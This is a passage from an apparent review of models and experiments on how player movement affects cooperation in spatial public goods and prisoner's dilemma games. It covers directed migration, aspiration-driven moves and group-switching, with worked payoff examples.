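Cooperation increased with β at every speed. When players moved slowly and β was large, cooperators took over completely. At β = 0.5 the outcome was close to that of random movement. Below that value, players who moved mainly towards cooperators did worse than players who moved at random. Higher speed reduced cooperation at every β.

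Example runs used v = 0.1, a speed at which random movement eliminates cooperators. When players moved toward cooperators, defectors did so too, and cooperators soon disappeared. At β = 0.5, a cluster of cooperators formed but was too small to survive. When players moved only to get away from defectors, the scattered cooperators gathered into one compact cluster, which grew until the whole population cooperated. The average number of defectors around each cooperator fell over time only in this last case.

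Xiao and colleagues checked this explanation with equations of motion for three players. If two cooperators and one defector all move towards cooperators, the distance between the defector and the cooperators shrinks to zero. If they all move away from defectors instead, the distance depends on where they start but is always greater than zero. With one cooperator and two defectors, moving away from defectors also leaves a larger distance than moving towards cooperators. The equations leave out payoffs and copying, so they explain the separation but not the spread of cooperation that follows.

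When the repulsive force was weak, cooperators died out at v = 0.1 even if players tried to leave defectors. Cooperation also fell when players interacted over longer distances. Group size may explain both results. Evenly spread players form groups of about seven, so each unit contributed returns only about 0.8 to the contributor. Repulsion keeps groups from growing much larger than that, while a longer interaction distance enlarges them. Approaching cooperators should also enlarge groups, which could partly explain why it performed poorly.

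Xiao and colleagues cite a lattice model of the prisoner's dilemma by Helbing and Yu, in which players move to sites surrounded by cooperators and cooperation spreads widely. Crowding may do less damage in that model because each site holds at most one player and players don't share a pool.

### Separating the movements of cooperators and defectors

When everyone follows the same rule, it is hard to tell whose movement matters. Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, varied the movements of cooperators and defectors separately. Their model has no individual players. It tracks the density of cooperators, u, and of defectors, v, at every point on a surface, and the remaining free space is w = 1 − u − v. Players reproduce and die instead of copying one another. The density of cooperators changes according to

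∂u/∂t = u[w(b + f_C) − d] + D_C∇²u − A_C∇·(uw∇u) + R_C∇·(uw∇v).

The first term covers births and deaths. Births increase with the cooperators' average payoff f_C and decrease as free space runs out. The second term is random movement at rate D_C. The last two terms describe directed movement. A_C is how strongly cooperators move towards higher densities of cooperators, and R_C is how strongly they move away from defectors. The equation for defectors has the same form, with its own rates D_D, A_D and R_D.

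Funk and Hauert set the death rate d at 1.2 and the basic birth rate b at 1, so the population dies out unless cooperators produce enough of the public good. With groups of up to eight and no spatial differences, the population can survive only when r is above about 2.37. The table shows how each kind of directed movement affects a population when r is just below that value.

| Directed movement | Effect on spatial differences in density | Effect on survival |
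|---|---|---|
| cooperators towards cooperators | increases them | survival more likely |
| defectors away from defectors | increases them | survival more likely |
| cooperators away from defectors | evens them out | extinction more likely |
| defectors towards cooperators | evens them out | extinction more likely |

Surprisingly, cooperators do harm by fleeing defectors. Defectors gather where the public good is richest, so cooperators who avoid them move from the centre of a productive area to its edge. Defectors follow them as they move into empty space, and the cooperators eventually become too thinly spread to produce enough. When defectors avoid one another, they leave the places where they have concentrated, which gives cooperators there a chance to build up.

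On the plane, Xiao and colleagues' rule of leaving defectors combines a movement that Funk and Hauert find harmful, cooperators fleeing, with one they find helpful, defectors scattering. The rule of approaching cooperators combines the other two movements, also one helpful and one harmful. Leaving may therefore succeed more because defectors scatter than because cooperators escape. The number of players on the plane is also constant, so cooperators don't die if they spread out too far. Running the plane model with only one strategy following the rule would show which movement matters more.

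*Sensitivity-driven migration and the evolution of cooperation in multiplayer games* gives some evidence that escaping defectors can by itself help cooperation. In this model, players form small groups, and cooperators move more often when defectors surround them, while defectors move at the same rate everywhere. Cooperation could increase under these rules.

Attraction between cooperators had the strongest effect in Funk and Hauert's model and could eliminate defectors altogether, but this result is the least reliable. Cooperators attract more cooperators, which makes the area still more attractive. If the attraction outweighs random movement (A_C·u·w > D_C), the density develops sudden jumps. Defectors disappeared only after these jumps had formed, and from then on the numerical solution depends on how finely the program divides the surface.

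### Following the public good

Funk and Hauert found that cooperators became more common, and the population larger, whenever clusters formed. A more recent model, presented in *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives a different result. It treats the public good as a substance that cooperators produce, that both cooperators and defectors consume, and that spreads through space. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues start with a lattice of patches, each holding many individuals, and derive equations for the limit in which the patches become very small. Cooperators and defectors both tend to move to places with more of the good, and each strategy has its own sensitivity to differences in the amount.

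Without spatial differences, the default settings led to a stable mixture of about 70 per cent cooperators. When all players moved randomly at the same speed and the defectors' sensitivity was 1, this uniform state broke up once the cooperators' sensitivity passed about 6.5. Cooperators, defectors and the public good then concentrated in the same places. When defectors were more sensitive, cooperators also had to be more sensitive for clusters to form, because defectors moved in and used up the good wherever it began to accumulate.

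Clustering reduced the total numbers of cooperators and defectors and the total amount of the good below their levels in the uniform state. The totals were lower still when cooperators were more sensitive. At a sensitivity of 12, the population was concentrated in narrow spikes with few individuals in between. Crowding probably explains the decline, because each individual's death rate rises with the local density. A population packed into a few places therefore loses more members than the same population spread evenly.

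Clusters also formed when nobody followed the good but defectors moved at random much faster than cooperators. These clusters had the opposite effect, raising the totals. Zhao and colleagues found both patterns over a fairly wide range of birth and death rates, though not over all of them. Clustering is therefore not a reliable sign that cooperation has benefited, at least when the population size can change. In lattice models where a fixed number of players copy strategies, crowding affects payoffs but doesn't cause deaths, so clustering doesn't do this kind of harm.

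In all these models, the researchers decide how players respond to their surroundings, but players can also learn how to respond. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, players choose between moving, cooperating and defecting, which makes it difficult to separate learning to move from learning to cooperate. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) avoids this by letting individuals learn only where to move, while each remains a cooperator or a defector. It can therefore show which movements benefit each strategy, but not whether cooperation would then spread.

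### Cleaners and polluters

Moving towards a better environment also lets defectors chase cooperators. Bara, Santos and Turrini (2023) examine this chase in *The Role of Space, Density and Migration in Social Dilemmas*, using a game in which defectors pollute their surroundings and cooperators clean them. A defector adds 1 unit of pollution to its own site and the four nearest sites, and smaller amounts to sites up to six steps away. A cooperator removes 5 units from its own site and the four nearest.

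A player loses 3.5 by cleaning and earns 3.5 by polluting. Switching from cleaning to polluting therefore gains the player 7 but adds 6 units of pollution at its own site, leaving it 1 better off. But if two adjacent players both clean, each is 5 better off than if both pollute.

In each round, cleaners and polluters alike can move to the least polluted empty site within a distance M, and they copy their most successful neighbour if that neighbour is doing better than they are. A lone cleaner has the cleanest site around and stays there until a polluter moves in. The cleaner then leaves and the polluter follows. If M is less than 6, the cleaner can never move outside the polluter's cloud of pollution, and the two drift across the lattice together.

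Polluters that chase cleaners can end up driving them together. When Bara and colleagues kept everyone's strategy fixed, polluters drove isolated cleaners from their positions until some landed next to other cleaners. Two neighbouring cleaners remove 10 units of pollution from each other's sites, which is usually enough to keep both in place even with polluters around them. More than half the population ended up in clusters, with cleaners in the middle and polluters around the edge, and average pollution fell.

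Once players could also copy strategies, the result depended on density. On a lattice of 50 × 50 sites with 60 per cent polluters at the start, movement reduced cleaning when there were fewer than about 41 players and increased it when there were more. Bara and colleagues had predicted this change at 37 to 43 players, when the polluters' clouds would cover the whole lattice if they didn't overlap. In sparser populations, a moving player was more likely to come across a polluter, whose effects reached six sites, than a cleaner, whose effects reached only one. Cleaners rarely met and could not form lasting clusters.

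This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that movement helped most in sparse populations. But 41 players on 2,500 sites is a density of only 0.016, far below anything they considered sparse. The games also differ, because a cleaner removes 5 units from each nearby site however many players live there, so crowding does not dilute the benefit as it does in a public goods game.

With 50 players, cleaning also became much more common when M reached 6, which is just far enough to escape a polluter's cloud. Longer moves helped cleaners escape but also helped polluters invade. These figures are averages over runs that often ended with nearly everyone cleaning or nearly everyone polluting, so a higher average mostly means that more runs ended with nearly everyone cleaning.

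*Effects of migration perceptual radius and game interaction radius on cooperation evolution* finds an even less regular effect of distance in the prisoner's dilemma. When players could sense others only at very short range, cooperators had too little guidance to form groups. At a somewhat longer range, cooperation dropped sharply because defectors tracked cooperators efficiently and broke up their groups. Cooperation recovered strongly at a longer range still, where cooperators could form groups before defectors reached them, and declined again when the range was long enough for large numbers of defectors to follow.

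### Punishers who leave

A cooperator surrounded by defectors might also stay and punish them. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017) study punishers, who contribute like cooperators but can also fine defectors. After each game, a punisher counts the defectors in the group. If there are at most θ, it fines each one β at a cost γ to itself. If there are more, it fines nobody and moves to a random empty site nearby. A punisher with θ = 0 leaves whenever it meets a defector, while one with θ equal to the group size always stays. The lattice has Moore neighbourhoods and a density of 0.5, and κ = 0.1.

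Cong and colleagues first had punishers compete only with defectors. When the cost of punishing was high (γ = 0.7, with a fine of 1), punishers took over at a lower r with an intermediate θ than with either extreme. When the cost was low, they did best by always staying. Leaving in response to a single defector was never the best choice, whatever the cost. At r = 2, punishers who did so lost to defectors for every combination of cost and fine.

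The threshold works partly by limiting how much a punisher spends. A punisher that fines five defectors at γ = 0.7 pays 3.5 in a single game, but with θ = 2 it never pays more than 1.4. But if θ is too low, defectors escape almost all fines, and punishers move so often that they can't form clusters.

Cong and colleagues studied a case where punishing took little from a punisher's payoff (γ = 0.3). Punishers always needed a lower r to gain a foothold if they tended to stay, even when they were rare and surrounded by defectors. A stronger tendency to leave helped them take over the whole population, but only if they made up less than about 4 per cent of it at the start.

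Adding ordinary cooperators can change the outcome because they benefit from the fines without bearing the cost of punishing. At low r they died out, and the outcome was the same as without them. At higher r they could compete with defectors and became the punishers' main rivals. Punishers then generally did better the more readily they left, since each departure saved them the cost of punishing.

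Punishers who leave also stop punishing, so the simulations can't separate the benefit of a new location from the money saved by not punishing. In a version where punishers stopped punishing but stayed put, any remaining advantage of an intermediate θ would have to come from the savings alone.

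## Moving when payoffs fall below expectations

In *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals* (2011), Roca and Helbing model players who see only their own payoffs. Unlike players who flee defectors, they don't need to know what their neighbours did. They don't copy anyone and can't tell in advance whether another site is better. A player who earns less than it has come to expect may change strategy, move, or do both. Otherwise, it usually keeps its site and strategy. Cooperation can become common under this rule even if the population starts with no cooperators.

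### Aspiration and satisfaction

The lattice has empty sites and Moore neighbourhoods, so a group has at most nine members. Players take part in their own game and in all their neighbours' games. Each player remembers its best payoff, π_max, and its worst, π_min, and expects something in between:

a = α·π_max + (1 − α)·π_min.

Here a is the player's aspiration and α is its greed, a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 a player expects only the worst payoff it remembers, and at α = 1 it expects the best. Its satisfaction is

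s = π − a + η,

where π is the latest payoff and η is a small random error that averages zero. If s is negative, the player changes strategy with probability tanh(|s|/8), a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The program then makes a separate draw, with the same probability, to decide whether the player moves to a random empty site within a distance R.

Players gradually forget their best and worst payoffs. A payoff above the remembered best, π_max, replaces it at once, but a lower payoff moves π_max only a fraction µ of the way towards the new value. The remembered worst payoff follows the same rule with the directions reversed. At µ = 0.01, a common choice, the gap between a remembered payoff and a constant current payoff halves in about 69 steps.

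In an example with invented numbers, a cooperator remembers a best payoff of 12 and a worst of 2, and its greed is 0.3, so its aspiration is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5. It has just earned 3, so without the random error its satisfaction is 3 − 5 = −2. It moves with probability tanh(0.25), or 0.24, and independently changes strategy with the same probability. It therefore does nothing with probability 0.57, only moves or only changes strategy with probability 0.18 each, and does both with probability 0.06. Its memories then shift to 11.91 and 2.01, which lowers its aspiration to 4.98.

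With a greed of 0.6, the same player would expect a payoff of 8 and would make at least one change with probability 0.80 instead of 0.43. In either case, it cannot tell whether its strategy or its location caused the shortfall.

### How cooperation starts among defectors

In a population of defectors, everyone earns 0 and expects 0, so each player's satisfaction equals the random error. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.1, half the players are slightly dissatisfied at any time, and a player switches to cooperation with an average probability of about 0.005 per step. In a population of 5,000, about 25 players become cooperators in the first step.

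Cooperation takes hold most easily where players are sparse. If r = 5 and three defectors are neighbours only of one another, one who starts cooperating earns 2 and the others earn 5 each, so all three are better off than before. With the same r, a lone cooperator in a completely full neighbourhood earns −4 and switches back to defecting with probability 0.46 in the next update.

It also changes what the remaining defectors expect. If the cooperator in the group of three leaves, the other two players' payoffs fall back to 0, but at α = 0.3 they expect 1.5. Each then switches to cooperation with probability 0.19, compared with 0.005 before they had met a cooperator. Cooperation can spread this way without players copying it from each other.

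Defection can't spread by copying. In most lattice models, a defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns more than its neighbours, so they imitate it. Here the neighbours notice only that their own payoffs have fallen, and they keep cooperating if they still earn as much as they expect.

### Why moderate greed works best

Roca and Helbing find that moderate greed favours cooperation and clustering, but that increasing greed eventually destroys both. When greed is too low, defectors accept poor payoffs. For example, with greed of α = 0.05, defectors who lost their only cooperator would expect a payoff of only 0.25 and would switch with probability 0.03.

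The trouble with too much greed is that players stop tolerating small losses. Pichler and Shapiro (2016), in *Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, derive how satisfaction fades when a player's payoff stays constant. After t steps, and apart from the random error, it is approximately

s = [(π − π_min) − α(π_max − π_min)]·e^(−µt).

Greed lowers the starting value, and a shorter memory (a higher µ) makes the value fade faster. Players get used to a good payoff and are then easily upset.

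Suppose a cooperator inside a full block of cooperators earns 36, its best payoff so far, and the worst it remembers is 10. If the player directly beside it starts defecting, its payoff drops by 3.33, because the two share six games and each now pays it 5/9 less. Soon after reaching the block, the cooperator would tolerate this loss at either α = 0.3 or α = 0.8. But its memory of lower payoffs fades, so the same loss makes it dissatisfied once it has earned 36 for about 170 steps at α = 0.3, or 44 steps at α = 0.8. It may then defect or leave, which lowers the payoffs of the players around it.

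*Cooperation among mobile individuals with payoff expectations in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Lin, Yang and Shuai, 2011) reports a similar result for a related two-player model. Players who earned less than they expected either moved or reversed their strategy. Fairly low expectations brought cooperators together and made cooperation more common.

Roca and Helbing also studied populations in which greed could evolve. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Freeloaders will contribute eventually*, these populations moved towards cooperation whether players began slightly, moderately or very greedy. When players took a recent improvement as a sign of further gains and raised their expectations, however, individual returns rose at first, but cooperation and social ties later broke down. Selection can thus keep greed at a useful level, but only if players don't expect more than they have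 earned.

### Three measures and a second dilemma

*Effects of Environment Knowledge on Agglomeration and Cooperation in Spatial Public Goods* (Xia, Meloni and Moreno, 2012) rebuilds the model and tracks three quantities. Cooperation is the fraction of players who cooperate. Agglomeration is the average number of neighbours divided by eight, the maximum. Social instability is the fraction of players who moved in the last step.

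These measures are not interchangeable. Defectors can crowd together, which gives high agglomeration without cooperation, and a population can settle down because everyone has come to expect little. Social instability also has more than one definition. *Cooperation vs. Competition* (2011), a news article about Roca and Helbing's study, reproduces a caption in which it includes changes of strategy as well as location, so low values in the two studies don't mean quite the same thing.

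Agglomeration creates a second dilemma. Players in larger neighbourhoods take part in more games, so they earn more if everyone cooperates, but they also get back less of each unit they contribute. The table shows both effects at r = 5 for a player in an isolated square of four and for one deep inside a full block.

| | Isolated square of four | Inside a full block |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4 | 9 |
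| Games per player | 4 | 9 |
| Payoff if everyone cooperates | 16 | 36 |
| Payoff for a single player who defects | 15 | 40 |

A player who defects loses 1 in the small group but gains 4 in the full block, so free riding is most tempting in the most productive arrangement.

### The base model in numbers

Xia and colleagues put 5,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice. They set the movement range to R = 10, although the range made almost no difference. All the players began as defectors, but with r = 5, α = 0.3 and µ = 0.01, about 70 per cent ended up cooperating. Agglomeration rose and few players moved, which suggests that most were satisfied.

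The starting conditions are mild, however. With half the sites occupied at random, the mean group size is 5, the same as r. A player loses by contributing only in groups of six or more, which make up about 36 per cent of the total. The dilemma gets harsher as players gather, so the persistence of cooperation is more impressive than its initial appearance.

Next, Xia and colleagues gave players some knowledge of their neighbours. They tested six variants, in three classes, with the same settings as the base model.

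| Variant | What changes | Cooperation compared with the base model | Players moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | aspiration uses the best and worst payoffs remembered in the neighbourhood | about the same | few |
| Ib | aspiration uses the neighbourhood's average best and worst payoffs | about the same | few |
| IIa | satisfaction also depends on earning more than the neighbours | much lower | many |
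| IIb | as IIa, but only unusual aspirations count against satisfaction | lowest | few |
| IIIa | dissatisfied players who stay always change strategy; those who move pick one at random | about the same | few |
| IIIb | as IIIa, but those who move copy their most successful new neighbour | higher | very few |

### When neighbours shape expectations

The class I variants make a poor player in a rich neighbourhood expect more. Xia and colleagues suggest that these variants have so little effect because players in the base model already gather with others who have similar aspirations and satisfaction. They support this only indirectly, by showing that pictures of the final populations look alike.

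Another explanation follows from the formula for Ia. Looking at the whole neighbourhood can only raise the best payoff a player considers and lower the worst. At α = 0.3 the worst payoff has more than twice the weight of the best, so the two effects can easily cancel out, and aspirations may even fall. Xia and colleagues also varied r and greed in Ib and found a pattern similar to that of the base model, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular value of α.

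### When players want to beat their neighbours

In IIa, a player's satisfaction is its payoff minus both its neighbours' average payoff and its aspiration. Cooperation dropped sharply and large groups broke up. Small clusters of cooperators survived, usually surrounded by defectors, and players moved constantly. Xia and colleagues conclude that excessive competition can break up large groups.

The formula makes players competitive, but it also breaks up clusters whose members all earn the same, and it does so faster the more they earn. Take a full block in which every cooperator earns 36, remembers a worst payoff of 10 and has α = 0.3. Because their payoffs are equal, the first part of the formula is zero. Each player still subtracts an aspiration of 17.8, which makes it so dissatisfied that it moves with probability 0.98. Defectors who have never earned anything expect nothing, so they stay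 put.

IIb removes this problem by subtracting only the difference between a player's aspiration and the neighbourhood average. Equal cooperators can now be satisfied, yet cooperation fell even further. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every game they share, so cooperators next to them tend to fall behind and become dissatisfied. In the base model they could get used to a slightly lower payoff, but in IIb the comparison starts again each round. IIb is therefore better evidence than IIa that comparing oneself with neighbours harms cooperation. Across different values of r and greed, a little cooperation survived only when r was high.

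In both variants agglomeration stayed around 0.5, which is what random placement gives on a half-full lattice. Xia and colleagues call this the lowest possible value, but if players filled every second column, each would have two neighbours and agglomeration would be 0.25. The players in class II therefore neither gathered nor avoided one another.

### When dissatisfied players respond differently

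Class III keeps the original aspiration and satisfaction but no longer draws changes of strategy and site separately. A dissatisfied player moves with the usual probability, and if it stays, it always changes strategy. In IIIa, a player that moves chooses either strategy with equal probability, since it knows nothing about its new surroundings. Xia and colleagues regard this as more rational than changing strategy and site independently.

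Taken literally, the rule also makes players change strategy far more readily. A tiny negative random error can trigger a change, because a slightly dissatisfied player almost always stays and must then change strategy. Nearly half of the initial defectors would become cooperators in the first step, compared with 0.5 per cent in the base model. Starting from defectors alone is therefore a much weaker test here. Social instability counts only moves, so it could be low even when many players change strategy.

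In IIIb, players who move copy the most successful neighbour at the new site. Cooperation and agglomeration rose, and cooperators formed very large groups that almost joined into one. Cooperation also remained considerable when r was low and greed high, even though more players were moving. A newcomer at the edge of a large cluster would usually copy a cooperator, because at r = 5 a cooperator on a straight border of a full lattice earns 21 and the defector facing it earns 15.

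### The same rule without a lattice

Xia and colleagues call agglomeration a fundamental ingredient of cooperation. The two rise and fall together in most of their six variants, but cooperation could also cause agglomeration, because players who earn well in crowded places stay there. All six variants let players move, so there is no case without movement for comparison.

Pichler and Shapiro tested the rule in a network where distance does not matter. A dissatisfied player can add a link to a random player or drop a link to a random neighbour instead of moving, and it can still change strategy. Each of these three changes has its own random draw. All 1,000 players start as defectors without links.

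At r = 4 and α = 0.65, cooperation stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped. The jump came at a different time in each run, after about 15,000 steps in one of them. Cooperators hardly clustered, as the share of cooperators among their neighbours was almost the same as in the whole population. Spatial reciprocity can't explain much of this cooperation, so the satisfaction rule must be able to sustain it in some other way.

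In Pichler and Shapiro's model, cooperation crashes repeatedly when players are not on a lattice. After a long period of cooperation, players get used to their payoffs, and many become dissatisfied at about the same time and switch to defection. Payoffs then fall far below what players remember, and this dissatisfies them enough that they return to cooperation. The share of cooperators sometimes falls almost to zero before it recovers. Swings this large do not occur on the lattice, where a player affects only nearby sites. The model also updates all players at once, and Pichler and Shapiro suggest that asynchronous updating might make players less likely to switch together.

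Greedier players cooperated more here, especially at low r, although greed also made crashes more frequent. When r was at least 10, cooperation was high at every level of greed. The advantage that Roca and Helbing found for moderate greed thus seems to depend on the lattice, perhaps because cooperators on a lattice form clusters that they can lose.

In *Cooperation vs. Competition*, Roca argues that the way people decide is the key factor, and that cooperation is much easier to explain if people seek a satisfactory result than if they optimise or imitate. The network results support this claim for models. Pichler and Shapiro cite experiments in which participants often did not imitate their most successful neighbour, which counts against strict imitation but doesn't show that people follow this particular rule. Roca also called for more evidence on how people decide in such situations.

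### Movement that slows down by itself

In models of random movement, the researcher sets how often or how fast players move. Under Roca and Helbing's rule, the rate depends on each player's satisfaction. A player moves about once every four steps when its satisfaction is −2, about once every 200 steps when it is zero, and practically never when it is 1.

Players therefore move often until the population settles into a better arrangement, and seldom after that. This is probably why the range R has so little effect on Xia and colleagues' results, since settled players rarely use it. Players who leave when most of their neighbours defect also stop moving once they have found enough cooperators, but that rule sets the same standard for everyone, whereas aspirations depend on each player's past earnings. Neither rule makes a defector leave the cooperators it exploits.

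A weakness of self-limiting movement is that one departure can set off others. When a cooperator leaves a full block at r = 5, each of its eight neighbours loses a game worth 4. Even the closest neighbours would have lost only 3.33 if the cooperator had stayed and defected. Under the satisfaction rule, the loss can push neighbours below their aspirations, and the greedier they are, the more likely they are to follow. If players moved at a fixed rate, the departure would not make the neighbours more likely to move.

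## Moving between separate groups on a grid

On a lattice with overlapping groups, a player who leaves changes several games at once. Other models avoid this by putting a whole group in each cell of a grid, or at each node of a network. Each player plays one game per round with the others in its cell, and changes group by moving to another cell. A move therefore affects only the group the player leaves and the one it joins. Contributors can benefit only from other contributors in their own cell.

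### How departures change the return

Players in some of these models can contribute part of what they have. Suppose each player in a group of n starts the round with 1 unit. A player who contributes c earns 1 − c + r·c̄, where c̄ is the group's average contribution. The player's return on each unit contributed, r/n, changes whenever someone joins or leaves the group.

In a group of four with r = 2, suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth is a free rider. Everyone gets 1.5 from the pool. If the free rider leaves, the other three get 2 each. If a contributor leaves instead, the remaining players get 1.33 each. In both cases the return per unit contributed rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so a departure can make the remaining players poorer and still give them more reason to contribute.

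Group sizes become uneven even if players move without regard to payoffs. If a large population starts in groups of four and everyone then moves to a random cell, about 9 per cent of players end up alone or in pairs, where contributors at r = 2 get back at least as much as they put in. Another 37 per cent end up in groups of six or more, where contributors get back a third or less of what they put in.

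With the usual payoff formula, a lone player gets back r for each unit contributed, so isolation removes the dilemma. *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism* (2023) avoids this by using a game in which a cooperator incurs a cost and only the other members of the group share the benefit. A lone cooperator therefore loses the cost and gets nothing back. Cooperation is harder to sustain in this game, but small groups can't make it seem easier by returning players' own contributions to them.

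### Leaving a group that pays too little

Tomassini and Antonioni (2021), in *Computational behavioral models in public goods games with migration between groups*, start with players spread equally over a fixed number of groups. A dissatisfied player may leave for another group chosen at random, so distance plays no role. They tried two sets of rules, blind and rational, both inspired by behavior in laboratory games. The blind version has two types of player, to imitate the variety among real participants. Letting players leave raised contributions and largely prevented free riding over a range of r where it would otherwise have prevailed.

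Two earlier models by the same researchers show in detail how rules of this kind can work, although groups overlap in both. In Tomassini and Antonioni (2019), *Computational Behavioral Models for Public Goods Games on Social Networks*, players know only their own contributions and earnings. They begin with a random contribution of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and then follow a simple rule:

- A satisfied player raises its contribution by 0.25 with probability one half, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.
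- A dissatisfied player lowers its contribution by 0.25, unless it is already zero.

A player is satisfied if its payoff at least equals its total contribution. Unlike the aspirations in Roca and Helbing's model, this standard does not depend on the player's past earnings.

With 500 players and groups of seven on average, contributions started near 0.5. They fell to about 0.1 when r was below roughly 1.8 and rose to the maximum when r was above 2.2. Changing the mean group size to five or thirteen made little difference. This makes sense because players compare what they receive with what they contributed, without calculating how much of their own contribution comes back to them.

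The stated standard of satisfaction does not quite fit these results. If everyone contributes the same amount, they all get back more than they put in at any r above 1, so contributions should rise even at r = 1.5. The results fit better if players are satisfied only when their net gain, what they receive minus what they contribute, is at least as large as their contribution. When contributions are equal, this requires r to be at least 2, which is close to where the simulated outcome changes.

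The remaining contributions at low r also follow from the rule. A player that contributes nothing is satisfied and soon tries 0.25. If this isn't profitable, it returns to zero in the next round. It therefore spends about two thirds of its time at 0 and one third at 0.25, for an average of 0.08. Contributions in laboratory experiments also tend to level off above zero, at around 10 to 20 per cent of what people have, but the model's similar figure depends on its step size and on how often players try a higher contribution.

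*Public Goods Games on Coevolving Social Network Models* (2020) adds the option to leave a group. With probability p, a dissatisfied player drops its link to the group that gives it the lowest payoff and links to a random player instead. Otherwise, it lowers its contribution as before. At p = 0.5, contributions changed from low to high between r = 1.8 and r = 2.0, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 on the fixed network. At r = 1.8, contributions settled at about 0.4, and raising p to 0.8 brought them above 0.5.

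Some of this gain may arise because players who leave don't lower their contributions in that round, rather than because they find better partners. At p = 0.8, dissatisfied players cut their contributions only a fifth of the time, not counting failed attempts to leave, so contributions would fall more slowly even if every new group were as bad as the old one. Leavers also did about equally well whether they chose a random group or favoured groups with high payoffs, which suggests that the destination mattered little. A version in which dissatisfied players sometimes did nothing instead of leaving would show how much of the gain comes from the move itself.

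### Who leaves and who stays

When players leave groups because their payoffs are too low, they can still become sorted by strategy without anyone knowing who contributed. Within a group, cooperators earn less than defectors, so they are more likely to find their payoff too low. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* describes an earlier simulation by Ichinose and Arita in which cooperators often left groups with many defectors for this reason, and the two strategies became unevenly distributed between groups.

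The sorting works better when players demand higher returns. In *Walk Away in groups*, players leave groups whose returns are too low, and cooperators have an advantage when the required return is high. These demanding players move often at first but seldom once selection has favoured cooperators. Movement that stays frequent is less useful. In *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, the cooperators' response to defectors helps cooperation when the underlying rate of movement is low. When everyone moves often, the condition for cooperation to spread no longer includes this benefit.

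In Tomassini and Antonioni's network models, a player who contributes nothing never becomes dissatisfied enough to leave. Free riders therefore stay put while contributors move away from them. This gives contributors an advantage they may not have among real people, because human free riders can look for a group to exploit.

### Charging for moves and rewarding those who stay

Ibrahimli, Tomassini and Antonioni (2024) put the groups on a grid in *Migration costs and rewarding schemes in spatial public goods games*. All groups start at the same size, and players can adjust their contributions each round. A dissatisfied player can move only to a neighbouring group. The simulations test a cost for moving and a reward for staying in the same group for several rounds, separately and together.

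The reward alone was less effective than the moving cost at achieving full cooperation. With both, cooperation was high even when r and the probability of moving were low. Players pay this cost only when they move, whereas mobile players in Lee and colleagues' model of overlapping groups pay a fee whether or not they move.

A likely weakness of the reward is that free riders can also earn it by staying. It is less clear why the cost of moving helps, since it also applies to contributors trying to escape, but it may keep groups together long enough for contributions to build up. The result of combining the reward and the cost is consistent with this, because cooperation was high although players seldom moved. Comparing that result with a run in which players received the reward but could not move would show whether changing groups still contributed anything.

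### Free riders who follow contributors

People do move to exploit others. In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) ran a public goods game with 90 students at the University of Karlsruhe, divided into ten populations of nine. Each population began as three groups of three and played 30 rounds. Before every round after the first, participants could stay, join another group or start a new one. Changing groups cost 5 units of experimental currency. Everyone could see the size and average contribution of every group in earlier rounds.

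Each person received 10 tokens per round. A token kept was worth 1 unit, while a token contributed paid a smaller amount to every member of the group. Ehrhart and Keser reduced this amount as the group grew, but slowly enough that the total return to the group rose. This total return is equivalent to the synergy factor r. The last column of the table gives the return to a contributor in a model where r stays at 2.

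| Group size | Return to the contributor per token | Total return to the group per token | Return to the contributor if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.22 |

In the experiment, contributing always reduced the individual's own earnings, even in a group of one. The population as a whole would have earned the most by forming a single group of nine and contributing everything.

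Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then usually fell, and people left to start again elsewhere. A population made 41 group changes on average, and the mean group size was 4.6. People who contributed more over the whole experiment tended to leave larger groups (rank correlation 0.42) and join smaller ones (−0.39). They did not change groups more often than free riders, but they moved earlier in a group's growth. Ehrhart and Keser conclude that the more cooperative participants continually moved away from the less cooperative ones, who kept following them.

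The payoffs made it worthwhile for free riders to follow contributors. Four people who all contribute 10 tokens earn 22 each. If a free rider joins them, the contributors' earnings fall to 20, while the free rider earns 30, or 25 after paying to move. If the newcomer contributes everything instead, all five earn 25 before the moving cost. Contributors therefore had reason to welcome new members but could not keep free riders out.

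A person who paid 5 to start a new group and then contributed all 10 tokens alone was left with only 2 units for the round. Yet the founders of 21 of the 32 new groups contributed everything, which Ehrhart and Keser interpret as a signal to others that they were willing to cooperate. If players in a model move at random, they can't use such signals, and free riders can't choose the most generous group.

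Contributions averaged 5.17 tokens, just over half of what people had, and declined slightly over time. Ehrhart and Keser had no comparison group of people who could not move, so we can't tell whether mobility caused this fairly high average.

### Experiments that vary how easily people can move

*Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment* (Kobayashi, 2014) compared three conditions, in which participants could not move, could move at a high cost or could move at a low cost. The experiment involved 168 participants in 40 groups. Cooperation was lower in larger groups in all three conditions. When moving was easier, cooperative groups were more likely to grow, so groups went through the cycle of growth and decline faster, but the overall level of cooperation was the same.

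This is the most direct evidence against expecting people to gain from leaving as simulated players do, though it comes from one set of conditions and a short conference report. Kobayashi suggests first making it easier to move, so that cooperators can get away, and then restricting movement to keep free riders out, but the experiment did not test this sequence. Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) make a more favourable case for leaving in *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, also based on a behavioural experiment.

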